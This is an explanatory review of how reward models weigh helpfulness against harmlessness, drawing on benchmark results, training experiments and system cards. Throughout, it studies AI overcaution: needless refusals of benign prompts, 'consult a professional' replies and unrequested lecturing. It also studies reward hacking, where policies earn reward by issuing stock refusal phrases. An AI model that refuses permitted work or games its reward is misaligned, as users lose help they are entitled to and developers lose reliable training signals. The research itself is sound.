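*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 reward models, including general language models acting as judges, on both helpfulness and harmlessness, so its results can show whether models that judge one well also judge the other well. The benchmark covers 37 kinds of helpfulness request and 12 kinds of harmful request, with prompts mostly from real conversations. GPT-4 Turbo scored replies from 14 language models, and these scores determined which reply in each pair counted as better. In a sample of pairs, human annotators agreed with that choice 75.4% of the time for helpfulness and 78.0% for harmlessness.

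The models that were best at judging one quality were often mediocre at judging the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first for helpfulness, choosing the better reply in 83.8% of pairs, but fourth for harmlessness, with 76.4%. Starling-RM-34B came second for harmlessness and tenth for helpfulness. Zhou and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.57 between the two qualities among the top ten models and interpreted it as a trade-off.

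Across all 19 models, by contrast, reward models that were better at judging one quality were generally better at judging the other. The rank correlation is about +0.69 in the published pairwise results and about +0.55 on a harder test, in which a reward model had to rank the best reply above several others. Selecting only the top models can create a negative correlation by itself, because a model with a mediocre score on one quality needs a high score on the other to reach the top ten.

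This correlation is across reward models, whereas the −0.652 that Lee and colleagues reported is across responses. A reward model could score both helpfulness and harmlessness accurately and still give low harmlessness scores to most of the helpful replies to dangerous questions. A poor reward model could give positively correlated scores for the two qualities because it rewarded politeness in both.

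Zhou and colleagues also found that a single harmlessness score can hide large differences between topics. The leading models were fairly consistent across types of helpfulness task but much less so across types of harm. On sexual content, some chose the better reply more than 70% of the time, while others did worse than chance. All were weak on privacy and intellectual property. General language models sometimes declined to choose between replies to harmful prompts because of their own safety training. A component inspection should divide harmful prompts by topic, since a reward model that performs well on violence could still train a policy badly on privacy.

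### What the scores can identify

XSTest's safe prompts can test whether harmlessness is measured independently. Answering and refusing are both harmless there, but answering is more useful. A score that responded only to harm would not consistently rank one above the other. The harmlessness-only models scored the refusal higher 94% of the time, so their scores depended on something besides harm. Dai and colleagues measured annotator agreement, which could not rule out this dependence.

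None of these measurements shows that adding helpfulness and harmlessness rewards is valid, because validity depends on a stated goal for the total. Li and colleagues compared weighted sums with human preferences, but only for rules within harmlessness. Rank correlation can't establish validity either, because two rewards can rank most responses differently and still have a meaningful sum. A buyer, for example, can sensibly weigh price against quality even when better goods usually cost more.

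Testing whether a developer can control the rewards separately requires trained policies, but most of this evidence concerns reward models alone. The exception is the study by Lee and colleagues, who did train policies. Raising the weight on harmlessness led those policies to refuse harmless questions, so its effect was not limited to dangerous requests.

Separate scores can also reveal a conflict between the rewards without identifying which one caused a behaviour. Suppose refusals of benign prompts increase during training, and the harmlessness model scores them above answers. The harmlessness reward is a likely cause, but the helpfulness model might also favour refusals on those prompts, or the language model might have generalised from refusing harmful ones. A developer could repeat the training with the harmlessness score held constant on benign prompts and everything else unchanged.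 If the refusals disappeared, the harmlessness scores on those prompts were necessary for them. If the refusals remained, the developer would have to examine the helpfulness reward, the harmful prompts or the training algorithm.

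## Refusal as reward hacking

When a harmlessness model scores refusals of benign questions above answers, a policy can earn reward by refusing without learning to recognise harm. These refusals are reward hacking if the score overstates the harm of answering, but intended caution if the score is accurate and the developer has chosen to trade some helpfulness for lower risk. The replies may be identical in both cases, so researchers cannot distinguish them by refusal rate.

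### When a refusal is a hack

*Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of methods for learning from rewards, traces reward hacking to unintended shortcuts in the reward. A stock reply such as "I can't help with that" is one such shortcut if it gets a high harmlessness score on every prompt. A policy can then score well by always giving that reply, without learning to distinguish a question about a murder in a novel from a question about a real one.

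In the invented checkpoint example, an answer to a benign question scored 3 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and a refusal scored 0 and 1, so the refusal won at a harmlessness weight of 4. If the question is about yogurt, there is no harm to avoid and the refusal's extra point is a mistake. If it is about a medicine's dose, the point may reflect a real risk of the model getting the dose wrong, and a cautious developer might want the refusal. The harmlessness score might also be accurate but the weight wrong, if the developer agrees that the risk is worth one point but meant to set the weight at 2, where the answer would win.

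The formal definition of reward hacking does not distinguish a badly chosen reward weight from an inaccurate reward score. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines it as optimising an imperfect proxy reward in a way that leads to poor performance on the true reward. The paper calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. When all stochastic policies are allowed, a proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward is unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant.

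If the true goal is $H+2S$ and the developer trains on $H+4S$, some change in the policy will therefore raise $H+4S$ and lower $H+2S$, even if both component scores are perfect. In the example, switching from answering to refusing raises $H+4S$ from 3 to 4 and lowers $H+2S$ from 3 to 2. The distinction between a wrong weight and a wrong score matters in practice because a developer can correct a weight by changing one number, but correcting a score usually requires new data or a new reward model.

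### Exaggerated replies at Anthropic

Bai and colleagues described an early case in 2022. At one stage of their project, many of their policies gave the same exaggerated replies to any remotely sensitive question. They recommended therapy and professional help to users who expressed any displeasure. These replies greatly limited the models' usefulness and were much like the "consult a professional" answers that Wang and colleagues later found.

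To find the cause, the researchers tracked a 52-billion-parameter policy during training, scoring its replies to red-teaming prompts separately from its replies to ordinary requests for help. They then compared these scores with the scores of replies in the human comparison data. The policy's scores were in the upper tail of the data for red-teaming prompts but within the usual range for requests for help. The researchers concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and probably under-optimised helpfulness.

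Both sets of scores came from the preference model that supplied the training reward. They show that the policy had moved beyond most of the harmlessness data, where the preference model had few examples to learn from. Whether people would have found the replies less harmful cannot be determined from these scores, and the evidence that something had gone wrong came from the replies themselves.

The way the researchers collected the data probably contributed. Crowdworkers chose the more harmful reply at each turn and the conversation continued from it, so harmlessness conversations tended to get worse as they went on, with few good responses after the first turn. In the finished dataset, about 42,000 of the 44,000 harmlessness comparisons came from the project's initial model, while 74,000 of the 118,000 helpfulness comparisons came from later, improved systems. The preference model was therefore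 trained on many more good examples of helping than of declining.

The researchers made this choice to let workers explore the models' weaknesses fully. They advised others to have workers choose the better reply instead. In early trials, however, some workers became confused and made labelling errors when they had to provoke harmful behaviour and also pick the least harmful reply.

Their immediate remedy was to use a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, which partly solved the problem. Since the prompt mix does not change which reply gets the highest reward, the improvement suggests that some exaggerated replies had spread from red-teaming prompts to ordinary requests through shared parameters, or that the policy had not trained enough on ordinary requests. Neither is a fault in the reward. The remedy left the preference model unchanged, so it could not train the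 policy to decline in a better way.

The preference models did not favour every unhelpful reply. In one of their worst errors, on a human-written test question about how US presidential elections work, they scored a detailed answer with subtle mistakes much higher than a reply that apologised for not knowing. A preference model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons can penalise a non-answer to an ordinary question and still reward one when the subject seems sensitive.

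### A reward designed to favour refusal

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect of a faulty reward directly. They trained Qwen3-VL models, which take images as well as text, to answer benign questions about images and refuse risky ones. One reward checked only the structure of the output and strongly favoured refusal. A second also checked for keywords from a reference answer. A much larger Qwen model, not used in training for this task, judged whether each response was reward hacking and compared it, on a scale from 0 to 10, with a response from the trained model before reinforcement learning.

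| Model size and reward | Responses judged to be hacking | Average change in judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, structure only | 42.6% | −0.98 |
| 2 billion parameters, with answer keywords | 25.5% | +0.21 |
| 32 billion parameters, structure only | 18.3% | −0.64 |
| 32 billion parameters, with answer keywords | 11.9% | +0.22 |

For the smaller model, the first reward rose throughout training while the judge's scores fell. Changing the reward reversed the average result at both sizes. Using a larger model reduced hacking but did not correct the first reward. The judge still rated 54.9% of the 32B model's responses worse than before, compared with 26.4% with the keyword reward.

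Adding more checks did not always reduce hacking. With a third reward that also checked for keywords describing the image, the 2B model's hacking rate rose slightly, to 27.7%. The rate was 36.7% on ambiguous questions, where it was harder to say whether the model should refuse. Hacking rates were also higher on these questions with the first two rewards.

The first reward was deliberately crude, so these results do not show how often learned harmlessness models fail this way. The judge also came from the same model family as the policies and may have made some of the same errors. But the experiment shows that a fault in the reward can cause both reward and refusals to rise while quality falls.

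Yao and colleagues also claim to show that reinforcement learning created new failures. They calculated the hacking rate among responses that earned more reward than the starting model's response to the same question, which was often higher than the overall rate. This links higher reward to hacking, but the calculation does not account for whether the starting model's response was also a failure. The comparisons with the starting model are better evidence of deterioration.

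An extreme version of the experiment gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else, so the best policy was to repeat the phrase whatever the question. With GRPO, the judge labelled 48% to 53% of responses as hacking, depending on the model's size, compared with 67% to 68% for RLOO. RLOO compares each response with the average of the others in its group but does not divide by the standard deviation, so it keeps the six-point gap that GRPO's normalisation removes. Yao and colleagues recommend GRPO when a reward may be unreliable. However, GRPO also raised the reward more slowly, so its lower hacking rate may partly reflect slower progress towards the same bad policy.

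### One total for reasoning and answer

In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026), how training assigned the rewards mattered as much as what they measured. The paper studies models that write out their reasoning before answering. These models may refuse an ambiguous request as soon as they identify a dangerous interpretation. Kim and Kumar wanted them to examine that interpretation and then decide whether they could help safely.

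They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. On harmful prompts, they used one reward for exploring the harmful interpretation in the reasoning and another for a safe final answer. On harmless prompts, they used a helpfulness reward that also penalised refusals.

The first design added the reasoning and answer rewards and applied the total to the whole response. Answer safety quickly levelled off near its maximum, but the reasoning became steadily more harmful, even on harmless prompts, where helpfulness also fell. GRPO's normalisation may have contributed. If all eight responses to a prompt have equally safe answers, their advantages depend only on the reasoning reward. Training would then adjust the answers according to a reward meant only for the reasoning.

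Kim and Kumar next discarded responses whose answers had already reached the maximum safety score. This made the reasoning less exploratory, because safe reasoning and safe answers tended to occur together in the starting model. In the final design, they applied the reasoning reward only to the reasoning and the safety reward only to the answer, and normalised each separately. Answers stayed safe, and the reasoning became more exploratory without the earlier runaway increase.

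The researchers then measured how often each trained model resisted attacks meant to make it comply with harmful requests, and how often it answered benign prompts that sounded dangerous. They plot the two rates but give a number only for their quadratic mean, $\sqrt{(s^2+c^2)/2}$, where $s$ is the share of attacks resisted and $c$ the share of benign prompts answered. Since $s$ cannot exceed 1, this mean sets an upper limit on the over-refusal rate. The last column shows how safe the models' answers were on two sets of harmful prompts when an attacker had written the start of the model's reasoning.

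| Rewards on harmful prompts | Combined score | Over-refusal at most | Answer safety under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer safety only | 0.892 | 23.1% | 0.869 and 0.769 |
| Reasoning and answer, one total | 0.910 | 19.0% | 0.894 and 0.798 |
| Reasoning and answer, separate segments | 0.930 | 14.6% | 0.901 and 0.815 |

Separate segments gave the best result on every measure, although the gain in answer safety over the single total was small. Each model was an average of four training runs, so the figures do not show how much individual runs varied. The quadratic mean also gives unbalanced models higher scores than an ordinary average would. A model that refused everything would score 0.707 instead of 0.5.

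As at Anthropic, safety scores were high while helpfulness fell. The harmlessness reward was not the obvious cause, because it had almost stopped influencing training when the reasoning reward made the model less helpful. The helpfulness curve also combined the quality of answers with the severity of refusals, so more frequent refusals may not explain all of its fall.

### No credit for a bare refusal

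Another approach is to change how annotators score refusals. In *Safe RLHF-V*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended Safe RLHF to models that take images. They scored harmlessness from −3 to 3, with negative scores for harmful responses. They told GPT-4o, which judged the trained models, to always score a refusal without explanation or guidance as 0. A refusal with a little reasoning can score 1, and a score of 2 or 3 requires a detailed attempt to discourage harm. The scale for labelling the training data was slightly more lenient, with basic refusals scoring 0 or 1.

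In one published comparison, a user asks how to manipulate colleagues without anyone noticing. One reply refuses in a single sentence. The other says manipulation is unethical and suggests honest ways to influence people. The judge called the longer reply both safer and more helpful.

The rule removes one shortcut, since a stock refusal can no longer get the highest harmlessness score. But a refusal still scores above a harmful answer, so training still favors declining over complying. There is also a good argument that an explanation can make a response less harmful, because it might change the mind of a user who might otherwise look elsewhere. Bai and colleagues wanted to reward their "hostage negotiator" style for this reason.

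But the rule also makes the harmlessness score partly a measure of helpfulness. Bare refusals score zero because, according to the instructions, they "contribute nothing useful", and higher scores depend on depth, detail and clarity. The helpfulness scale already covers these qualities, giving a bare refusal 0 and a refusal with a useful suggestion 1.

Suppose a reply that declines and explains scores 1 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness, while a bare refusal scores 0 for both. In the sum $H+wS$, the reply that explains is $1+2w$ points higher. If both had the same harmlessness score, it would be only 1 point higher. At $w=1$, the rule therefore triples the reward for explaining, and a developer who raises the harmlessness weight to prevent harm will also raise the reward for longer explanations. Ji and colleagues trained their reward models on rankings and safety labels, not directly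 on these scores, so the example shows only the direction of the effect.

The scale doesn't clearly cover answers to benign questions, such as a cake recipe, because its positive scores describe attempts to prevent harm. If the judge gives the recipe 0, refusing no longer has an advantage. But adding an unnecessary warning might earn a higher score, so the policy could learn to lecture instead of refuse.

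Ji and colleagues report average gains of about 34% in both safety and helpfulness, but their judge's instructions reward detail under both headings, so we cannot tell from the evaluation how much of the improvement was a reduction in harm. A clearer test would vary the length of an explanation without changing how well it discourages harm. If the longer version still scored higher for harmlessness, the score would be measuring something other than harm.

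*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a reward that scores safety separately. Its simplest version gives 1 point if a safety classifier labels both the reasoning and the answer safe, and 0 otherwise. A safe answer and a refusal both receive 1, so the score does not favour refusing benign prompts. The report warns that a model trained only on this score might still learn to refuse everything, because refusing reliably avoids unsafe output and the reward omits helpfulness. This could happen even if the safety score were accurate.

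The second version starts with a helpfulness score, $h$, and limits it for unsafe responses and refusals:

$$r=\begin{cases}\min(-10,\,h) & \text{if the reasoning or answer is unsafe}\\ \min(-5,\,h) & \text{if the answer is a refusal}\\ h & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This makes the penalty for refusing explicit, so a developer can change it without redefining harmlessness. However, because the training prompts all came from harmful categories, the highest rewards went to safe replies that the classifier did not count as refusals, such as a redirection to a lawful alternative. If the classifier counted both a bare refusal and a careful explanation as refusals, both would receive −5 unless their helpfulness scores were even lower, and the model would have little reason to explain. On one test set, about 17% of the responses the classifier labelled as refusals were not refusals.

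### Telling a bad weight from a bad reward

The easiest test, because it requires no further training, is to have the harmlessness model score a stock refusal and a normal answer to each of a set of benign prompts, much as Tanwar and Atanasova did with XSTest. If people agree that the answers are harmless but the model consistently scores the refusals higher, the harmlessness score is faulty, regardless of its weight in the overall reward. The test could also show whether such a fault caused the high refusal rates of the PPO models in the preference-vector study.

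*RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, contains a similar test, also built on XSTest. Where no language model had refused, the benchmark supplied the refusal "Sorry, but I can't assist with that." Separate sets of 100 dangerous and 100 offensive prompts test whether reward models still prefer refusals where they should. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) extends the idea to five response strategies, scored by five reward models and GPT-4o. Testing several wordings matters because a reward model may favour one familiar phrase. A developer could also score an irrelevant but harmless sentence. If a refusal scored much higher, the reward model would probably be rewarding the language of refusal as well as the absence of harm.

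The same scores can show whether changing the weight would be enough. On any prompt, refusing loses $L$ points of helpfulness and gains $G$ points of harmlessness, so refusal has the higher total when $w$ is greater than $L/G$. A weight can favour refusing the harmful prompt and answering the benign one only if

$$\frac{L_{\mathrm{harmful}}}{G_{\mathrm{harmful}}}<\frac{L_{\mathrm{benign}}}{G_{\mathrm{benign}}}$$

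In the two-prompt example from the theory, these ratios were 0.5 and 3, so any weight between them worked. A weight of 5 would be a bad choice because it favours refusing both prompts. Now suppose a different harmlessness model scores refusing only 2 points above answering on the harmful prompt but 4 points above it on the benign one, perhaps because the benign prompt contains a more alarming word. The ratios become 1 for the harmful prompt and 0.75 for the benign one. Weights above 1 favour refusing both prompts, weights below 0.75 favour answering both, and weights in between favour refusing only the benign one, so changing the weight cannot correct this reward.

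Changing the weight and training again tests the same thing in the policy. The table uses the earlier formula, with $\beta=0.5$ and a starting refusal rate of 10%:

| Weight | Usable reward: harmful and benign refusals | Faulty reward: harmful and benign refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% and 0.07% | 1.5% and 1.5% |
| 1 | 86% and 0.2% | 10% and 45% |
| 2 | over 99.9% and 1.5% | 86% and over 99.9% |

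If lowering the weight on the harmlessness reward restores answers to benign prompts while the model still refuses harmful ones, the old weight was too high. If both refusal rates fall, the reward probably does not distinguish benign from harmful prompts well enough, although a model that represents them too similarly could produce the same result. Very large weights can also damage training in other ways. Ji and colleagues found that some models trained with fixed weights produced gibberish, which would lower a helpfulness score without increasing refusals.

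A third test scores the policy with a preference model that was not used to train it. Bai and colleagues split their comparison data in half, trained a preference model on each half and used only one of the models to train the policy. The two models' scores agreed at first, but after about 150,000 training samples the model used in training gave the policy higher scores than the other did. This suggests that the policy had begun to exploit errors in its reward.

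Agreement between two such models is weaker evidence that the reward is sound because, as Bai and colleagues warn, both may fail in the same way. A judge trained on different labels would be a better check, as would people who had not labelled the training data. The question they are asked also matters, because asking whether an answer would cause harm tests the harmlessness score, while asking which reply is better overall makes the result depend again on how helpfulness and harmlessness are weighted.

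To call a refusal reward hacking, a researcher needs both the reward scores and some record of what the developer wanted the model to do, because no test of the scores can show that intention. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their own crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons, so a reward model could reproduce the workers' choices and still depart from the developer's wishes. Some chat models from 2023 refused to explain how to "kill" a computer process. Lambert argues in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it is inaccurate to blame the training method for such failures, because developers' guidelines for collecting data also set a desired balance between safety and other abilities. System prompts and separate safety filters can affect refusals too.

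## What model developers report

OpenAI has published two methods for turning its refusal guidelines into a reward. The earlier method adds a safety reward to a helpfulness reward, and the later one multiplies the two. Anthropic's recent system cards, the reports that accompany its new models, describe how often the models refuse but not the training rewards that shape those refusals.

### Rules as a reward

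Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, began with a simplified policy on erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. The policy sets an ideal response for each kind of request. The model should comply with benign requests and give a hard refusal, which is a short apology and a statement that it can't help, to requests for criminal advice. If someone expresses a wish to self-harm, the model should give a soft refusal, which also acknowledges the person's feelings and gently encourages them to seek help.

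The researchers broke this policy into propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user's request". A language model grader estimates the probability that each proposition is true. Rules then rank the possible combinations of true and false propositions. When the policy calls for a hard refusal, a brief and polite refusal ranks first, a judgmental one ranks lower and an answer with disallowed content ranks last. When the policy calls for compliance, a helpful answer ranks above a refusal.

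The total reward is

$$R_{\mathrm{tot}}(x,y)=H(x,y)+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

where $H$ comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons. Each feature $\phi_i$ is either the probability of one proposition or the probability that the response belongs to a broader class, such as "ideal". There are 18 to 23 features, depending on the type of response the policy calls for.

ENCORE derived its rule weights from the entropy of ratings, but Mu and colleagues fitted theirs to the rankings that the policy requires. They generated four responses of known rank for each of about 6,700 prompts, then minimised the average of

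$$\max\big(0,\;1+R_{\mathrm{tot}}(x,y_l)-R_{\mathrm{tot}}(x,y_w)\big)$$

over pairs in which $y_w$ should rank above $y_l$. A pair adds nothing to this loss once the better response leads by at least one point. Suppose the helpfulness model gives a harmful answer 3 points and a good refusal 1 point. The rules must then favour the refusal by at least 3 points. If the helpfulness scores were twice as spread out, the rules would have to favour it by 5.

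The fitted weights therefore adapt to the scale of the helpfulness reward, unlike a weight chosen by hand. They also depend on the helpfulness model, so a developer who replaced that model would need to fit the safety weights again, although this takes only a few minutes on a laptop.

### Fewer refusals, with some loss of safety

Mu and colleagues compared their method with two baselines. One used only helpfulness data. The other added safety ratings from experienced annotators, who scored responses from 1 to 7. These ratings made up about 1% of the reward model's training data.

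The first baseline model trained with the human ratings refused every benign prompt in the evaluation. The researchers traced this to the annotators' choice of examples. Only a third of the benign prompts came with a low-rated refusal, so the data contained three times as many high-rated refusals as low-rated ones. The reward model therefore scored refusals of benign prompts almost as high as helpful answers. The researchers added a low-rated refusal to every benign prompt and retrained the baseline. Even a very small share of safety data can evidently dominate a model's refusal behavior if that data lacks examples of when not to refuse.

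The table shows results for the largest models, which were comparable in size to GPT-4. Members of the research team labelled the responses for the first two columns without knowing which model had written them. For the last column, an automatic grader scored responses to 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT.

| Safety training | Benign prompts refused | Unsafe, all prompts | Unsafe, WildChat |
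|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness only) | 1.9% | 6.4% | 30.7% |
| Human ratings | 15.3% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Rule-based reward | 3.0% | 2.7% | 4.0% |

The model trained with the rule-based reward avoided most of the needless refusals but gave more unsafe responses than the model trained on human ratings. On WildChat, two other automatic detectors classed 4.1% and 4.8% of its responses as unsafe, compared with 1.0% and 1.2% of the other model's.

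Mu and colleagues summarise the results with an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of responses that were not unsafe and the share of benign prompts not refused. The rule-based model scored 97.1, the helpfulness-only model 95.8 and the human-ratings model 91.7. The helpfulness-only model had no safety training, yet it scored higher than the human-ratings model, which almost never gave an unsafe answer. Most of the prompts in the human evaluation were benign, so unsafe answers to harmful ones had little effect on the score. The F1 score also gives about equal weight to a percentage point of either failure, which many developers would not.

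The rules could also correct an overcautious reward. When the researchers added them to the reward model trained on human ratings, over-refusal by a medium-sized policy fell by about 16 percentage points. In the earlier theory, a larger safety reward increased refusals because refusing scored as more harmless than answering. Here the safety reward penalises needless refusals, so a larger one discourages refusals of benign prompts.

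### Changing the weights and the prompts

Mu and colleagues also replaced the fitted weights with fixed ones for five classes of response. Ideal responses scored 1, acceptable ones with flaws in style 1/3, unacceptable ones −1/3, illogical ones −1/3, and ones with disallowed content −1. They trained one medium-sized policy with these values and another with the values multiplied by ten.

In the published table of raw results, the headings for safety and over-refusal appear to be reversed for these runs, because the text describes the opposite pattern. Read in line with the text, the results are:

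| Weights on the rules | Unsafe | Benign prompts refused | Hard refusals in the ideal style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 3.8% | 9.7% | 2.9% |
| Fixed, times ten | 1.4% | 12.3% | 67.5% |
| Fitted | 5.5% | 6.3% | 76.7% |

The tenfold increase changed how the model refused much more than how often it refused. At the smaller scale, the helpfulness reward probably outweighed the rules' small preference for one style of refusal over another.

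The slight rise in over-refusal is surprising, since under the rules answering a benign prompt earns more points than refusing it. The rise is 2.6 percentage points, only a little larger than its standard error, so it may be due to chance. Labelling errors could also contribute. Human labellers disagreed with about 10% of the automatic labels that called for a hard refusal, and larger weights would strengthen the push to refuse prompts wrongly labelled this way.

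The fitted weights probably produced fewer needless refusals because they include a separate weight for a statement of refusal. On benign prompts, the definitions of the five classes don't mention such a statement, so the fixed weights penalise refusing only indirectly, for failing to answer the question. Scaling up that reward would not make it distinguish refusals from other responses that fail to answer.

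Raising the share of safety prompts in reinforcement learning improved safety but slightly increased over-refusal. Changing the ratio of prompts that called for hard refusals to prompts that called for compliance produced a clear trade-off between unsafe answers and over-refusal. Adding soft-refusal prompts improved the style of soft refusals without harming the other measures. A larger grader reduced over-refusal and left safety about the same, probably because it made fewer mistakes. On benign prompts, the total reward ranked a worse response above the ideal one in 33% of comparisons with the smallest grader and 1.5% with the largest.

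### Multiplying helpfulness and safety

Under the 2024 rules, the ideal response to a request for criminal advice was a brief refusal. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argued in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that training a model to choose between complying and refusing makes it too sensitive to how users phrase their requests. They gave OpenAI's o3 two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks material. It answered the neutrally worded one in full and refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

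Their alternative, safe-completion training, judges the response instead of the user's apparent intent. One reward model gives a safety score $s$ between 0 and 1, with lower scores for more serious violations of the policy. Another gives a helpfulness score $h$ between 0 and 1. A response can earn a high $h$ by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal well and offering useful alternatives. The reward is

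$$r=h\,s$$

Invented scores for four replies to a harmful request show how this compares with an equally weighted sum:

| Reply | $h$ | $s$ | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Safe alternative | 0.6 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Detailed unsafe answer | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Vague, partly unsafe answer | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

For the first three replies, the product is exactly one point lower than the sum. A constant difference does not affect training, so with only these replies available, the two rewards would lead to the same ideal policy. The general relationship is

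$$hs=(h+s-1)+(1-h)(1-s)$$

The last term is zero if either score is perfect, so the product differs from the equal-weight sum only when a reply falls short on both. It then rewards the reply more than the sum does. In the table, the sum ranks the bare refusal above the partly unsafe answer, and the product reverses that order. The product discourages the partly unsafe answer only if the model can find the safe alternative, which scores higher than both.

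The product also changes how much being more helpful increases the reward. Raising $h$ by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the sum, however safe the reply is. It adds $0.1s$ to the product, which is 0.1 for a fully safe reply and 0.04 for the partly unsafe one. If the safety score is zero, adding detail to the answer adds no reward. Similarly, making a useless reply safer adds almost nothing. The log-sigmoid transformation also multiplies two scores in effect, but it then takes the logarithm, so its penalty keeps growing as either score approaches zero.

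### Scales that act as weights

The formula has no reward weight, but the scoring scales still set the balance. If a formula adds the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, multiplying every helpfulness score by a constant changes the balance, while adding a constant has no effect. If it multiplies the two scores, adding a constant to every helpfulness score can change how replies rank, while multiplying by a constant does not.

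Yuan and colleagues evaluated their models with a rubric that grades helpfulness as 1 for a bare refusal, 2 for safety education, 3 for a partial answer or useful alternative, and 4 for a full answer. Suppose a developer converted these grades into training scores and multiplied each by a safety score. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 3 would give a bare refusal a helpfulness score of 0, whereas dividing the grade by 4 would give it 0.25. A full answer would score 1 either way. If the safety score were 0.2 for the full answer and 1 for the refusal, the full answer's product would be 0.2, which is higher than the refusal's under the first conversion (0) but lower under the second (0.25). The choice between two reasonable-looking conversions can therefore change which response is rewarded more, even without an explicit weight.

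The safety scale has the same kind of influence. On the first conversion, a useful alternative with perfect safety has a reward of 0.67. A full answer with a minor violation beats it if the grader scores the answer's safety at 0.8, but not at 0.5. Yuan and colleagues describe what the training scores reward but do not publish the numerical scales, so readers cannot work out which of these two responses GPT-5's training would have rewarded more.

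### The controlled comparison

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models with a setup similar to that of o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model. One received refusal training and the other safe-completion training, but both had the same architecture, amount of safety training and other training data. The researchers evaluated the models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four responses to each prompt.

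An automatic grader rated the safe-completion model safer on dual-use prompts, where the user might have a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Safety on clearly benign and clearly malicious prompts was about the same. Helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts, and by more than one point on the four-point scale on malicious ones. The gain on malicious prompts is large partly because of how the scale works: replacing a bare refusal with safety advice or a useful alternative raises the grade by one or two points. The training reward also encouraged this replacement.

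The helpfulness figures include only responses that the grader labelled safe, so the two models' averages may cover different prompts. The paper reports no refusal rate for benign prompts, so a higher average on those prompts could mean fewer refusals, better answers or both.

Human reviewers then compared the models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. The share of responses with the worst safety rating was a third lower for the safe-completion model. Reviewers found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model in 30%, with ties in the rest. They also usually judged that the safe-completion model's response struck the better balance between helping and avoiding harm.

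The average safety rating rose from 2.51 to 2.57 on a scale from 0 to 3, which the paper reports as statistically significant at the 0.1% level. The standard errors are so small that the paper seems to have treated several reviewers' ratings of the same prompt as independent, which would overstate the certainty. The difference in helpfulness is much larger, and its significance is less likely to depend on this assumption.

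This experiment supports the training method as a whole but does not isolate the effect of multiplying the two scores, because the fine-tuning examples differed as well as the reward. The safe-completion examples taught three kinds of response: a direct answer, limited high-level guidance, and a refusal that points to alternatives. OpenAI had also rewritten its policy on illicit behaviour to focus on whether a response would materially help someone cause harm. The other model's reward depended on whether it had refused correctly, so neither model was trained on a sum of the two scores. A direct test would keep the examples, policy and scores the same and train one model on $hs$ and others on $h+ws$ with several values of $w$.

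### o3 and GPT-5

Yuan and colleagues also compared two released models, o3 with refusal training and GPT-5 Thinking with safe-completion training. GPT-5 Thinking was about 9 percentage points safer on dual-use prompts and 10 points safer on malicious ones, and it was more helpful on all three kinds of prompt. Human reviewers rated 90% of its responses safe, compared with 85% for o3. They found GPT-5 Thinking more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3 more helpful in 32%.

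On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the grader judged 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's policy-violating responses to be moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models in the controlled pair were about equally safe on these prompts, but the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher for helpfulness, and its unsafe responses tended to be less harmful.

The two released models also differed in architecture, training data and general ability. A more capable model may be better at writing a useful answer that leaves out the dangerous details, whatever reward it was trained on. The comparison shows that OpenAI could use the method in a major release without losing safety or helpfulness relative to o3, but not how much of the improvement came from the reward.

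### What current system cards disclose

Anthropic measures responses to harmful and benign requests separately. Its 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.1 reports harmless responses to 98.76% of harmful requests, up from 97.27% for Opus 4, and gives refusal rates for benign requests. Harmless responses include safe alternatives as well as refusals.

Several cards from 2026 describe changes in this balance. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in cybersecurity coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also over-refused more often. In July, it reported that Claude Opus 5 had one of the lowest over-refusal rates among recent models. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that the model rarely over-refused but responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

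Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, contains a similar result for AI agents. Without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in production, Opus 5.5 helped with benign and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model tested, and it refused malicious requests the least often.

The cards do not show that Anthropic put more weight on harmlessness for Sonnet 5 and less for Opus 5.5. New data, a different prompt mix or a better ability to recognise harm could also have changed the refusal rates. The card for Fable 5.1 says only that training after the initial stage aimed to align the model with the values in Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published statement of how its models should behave. Its account of training lists no reward terms or weights. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the card for the models that followed in November,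 the blogger thezvi found no meaningful change in the training section.

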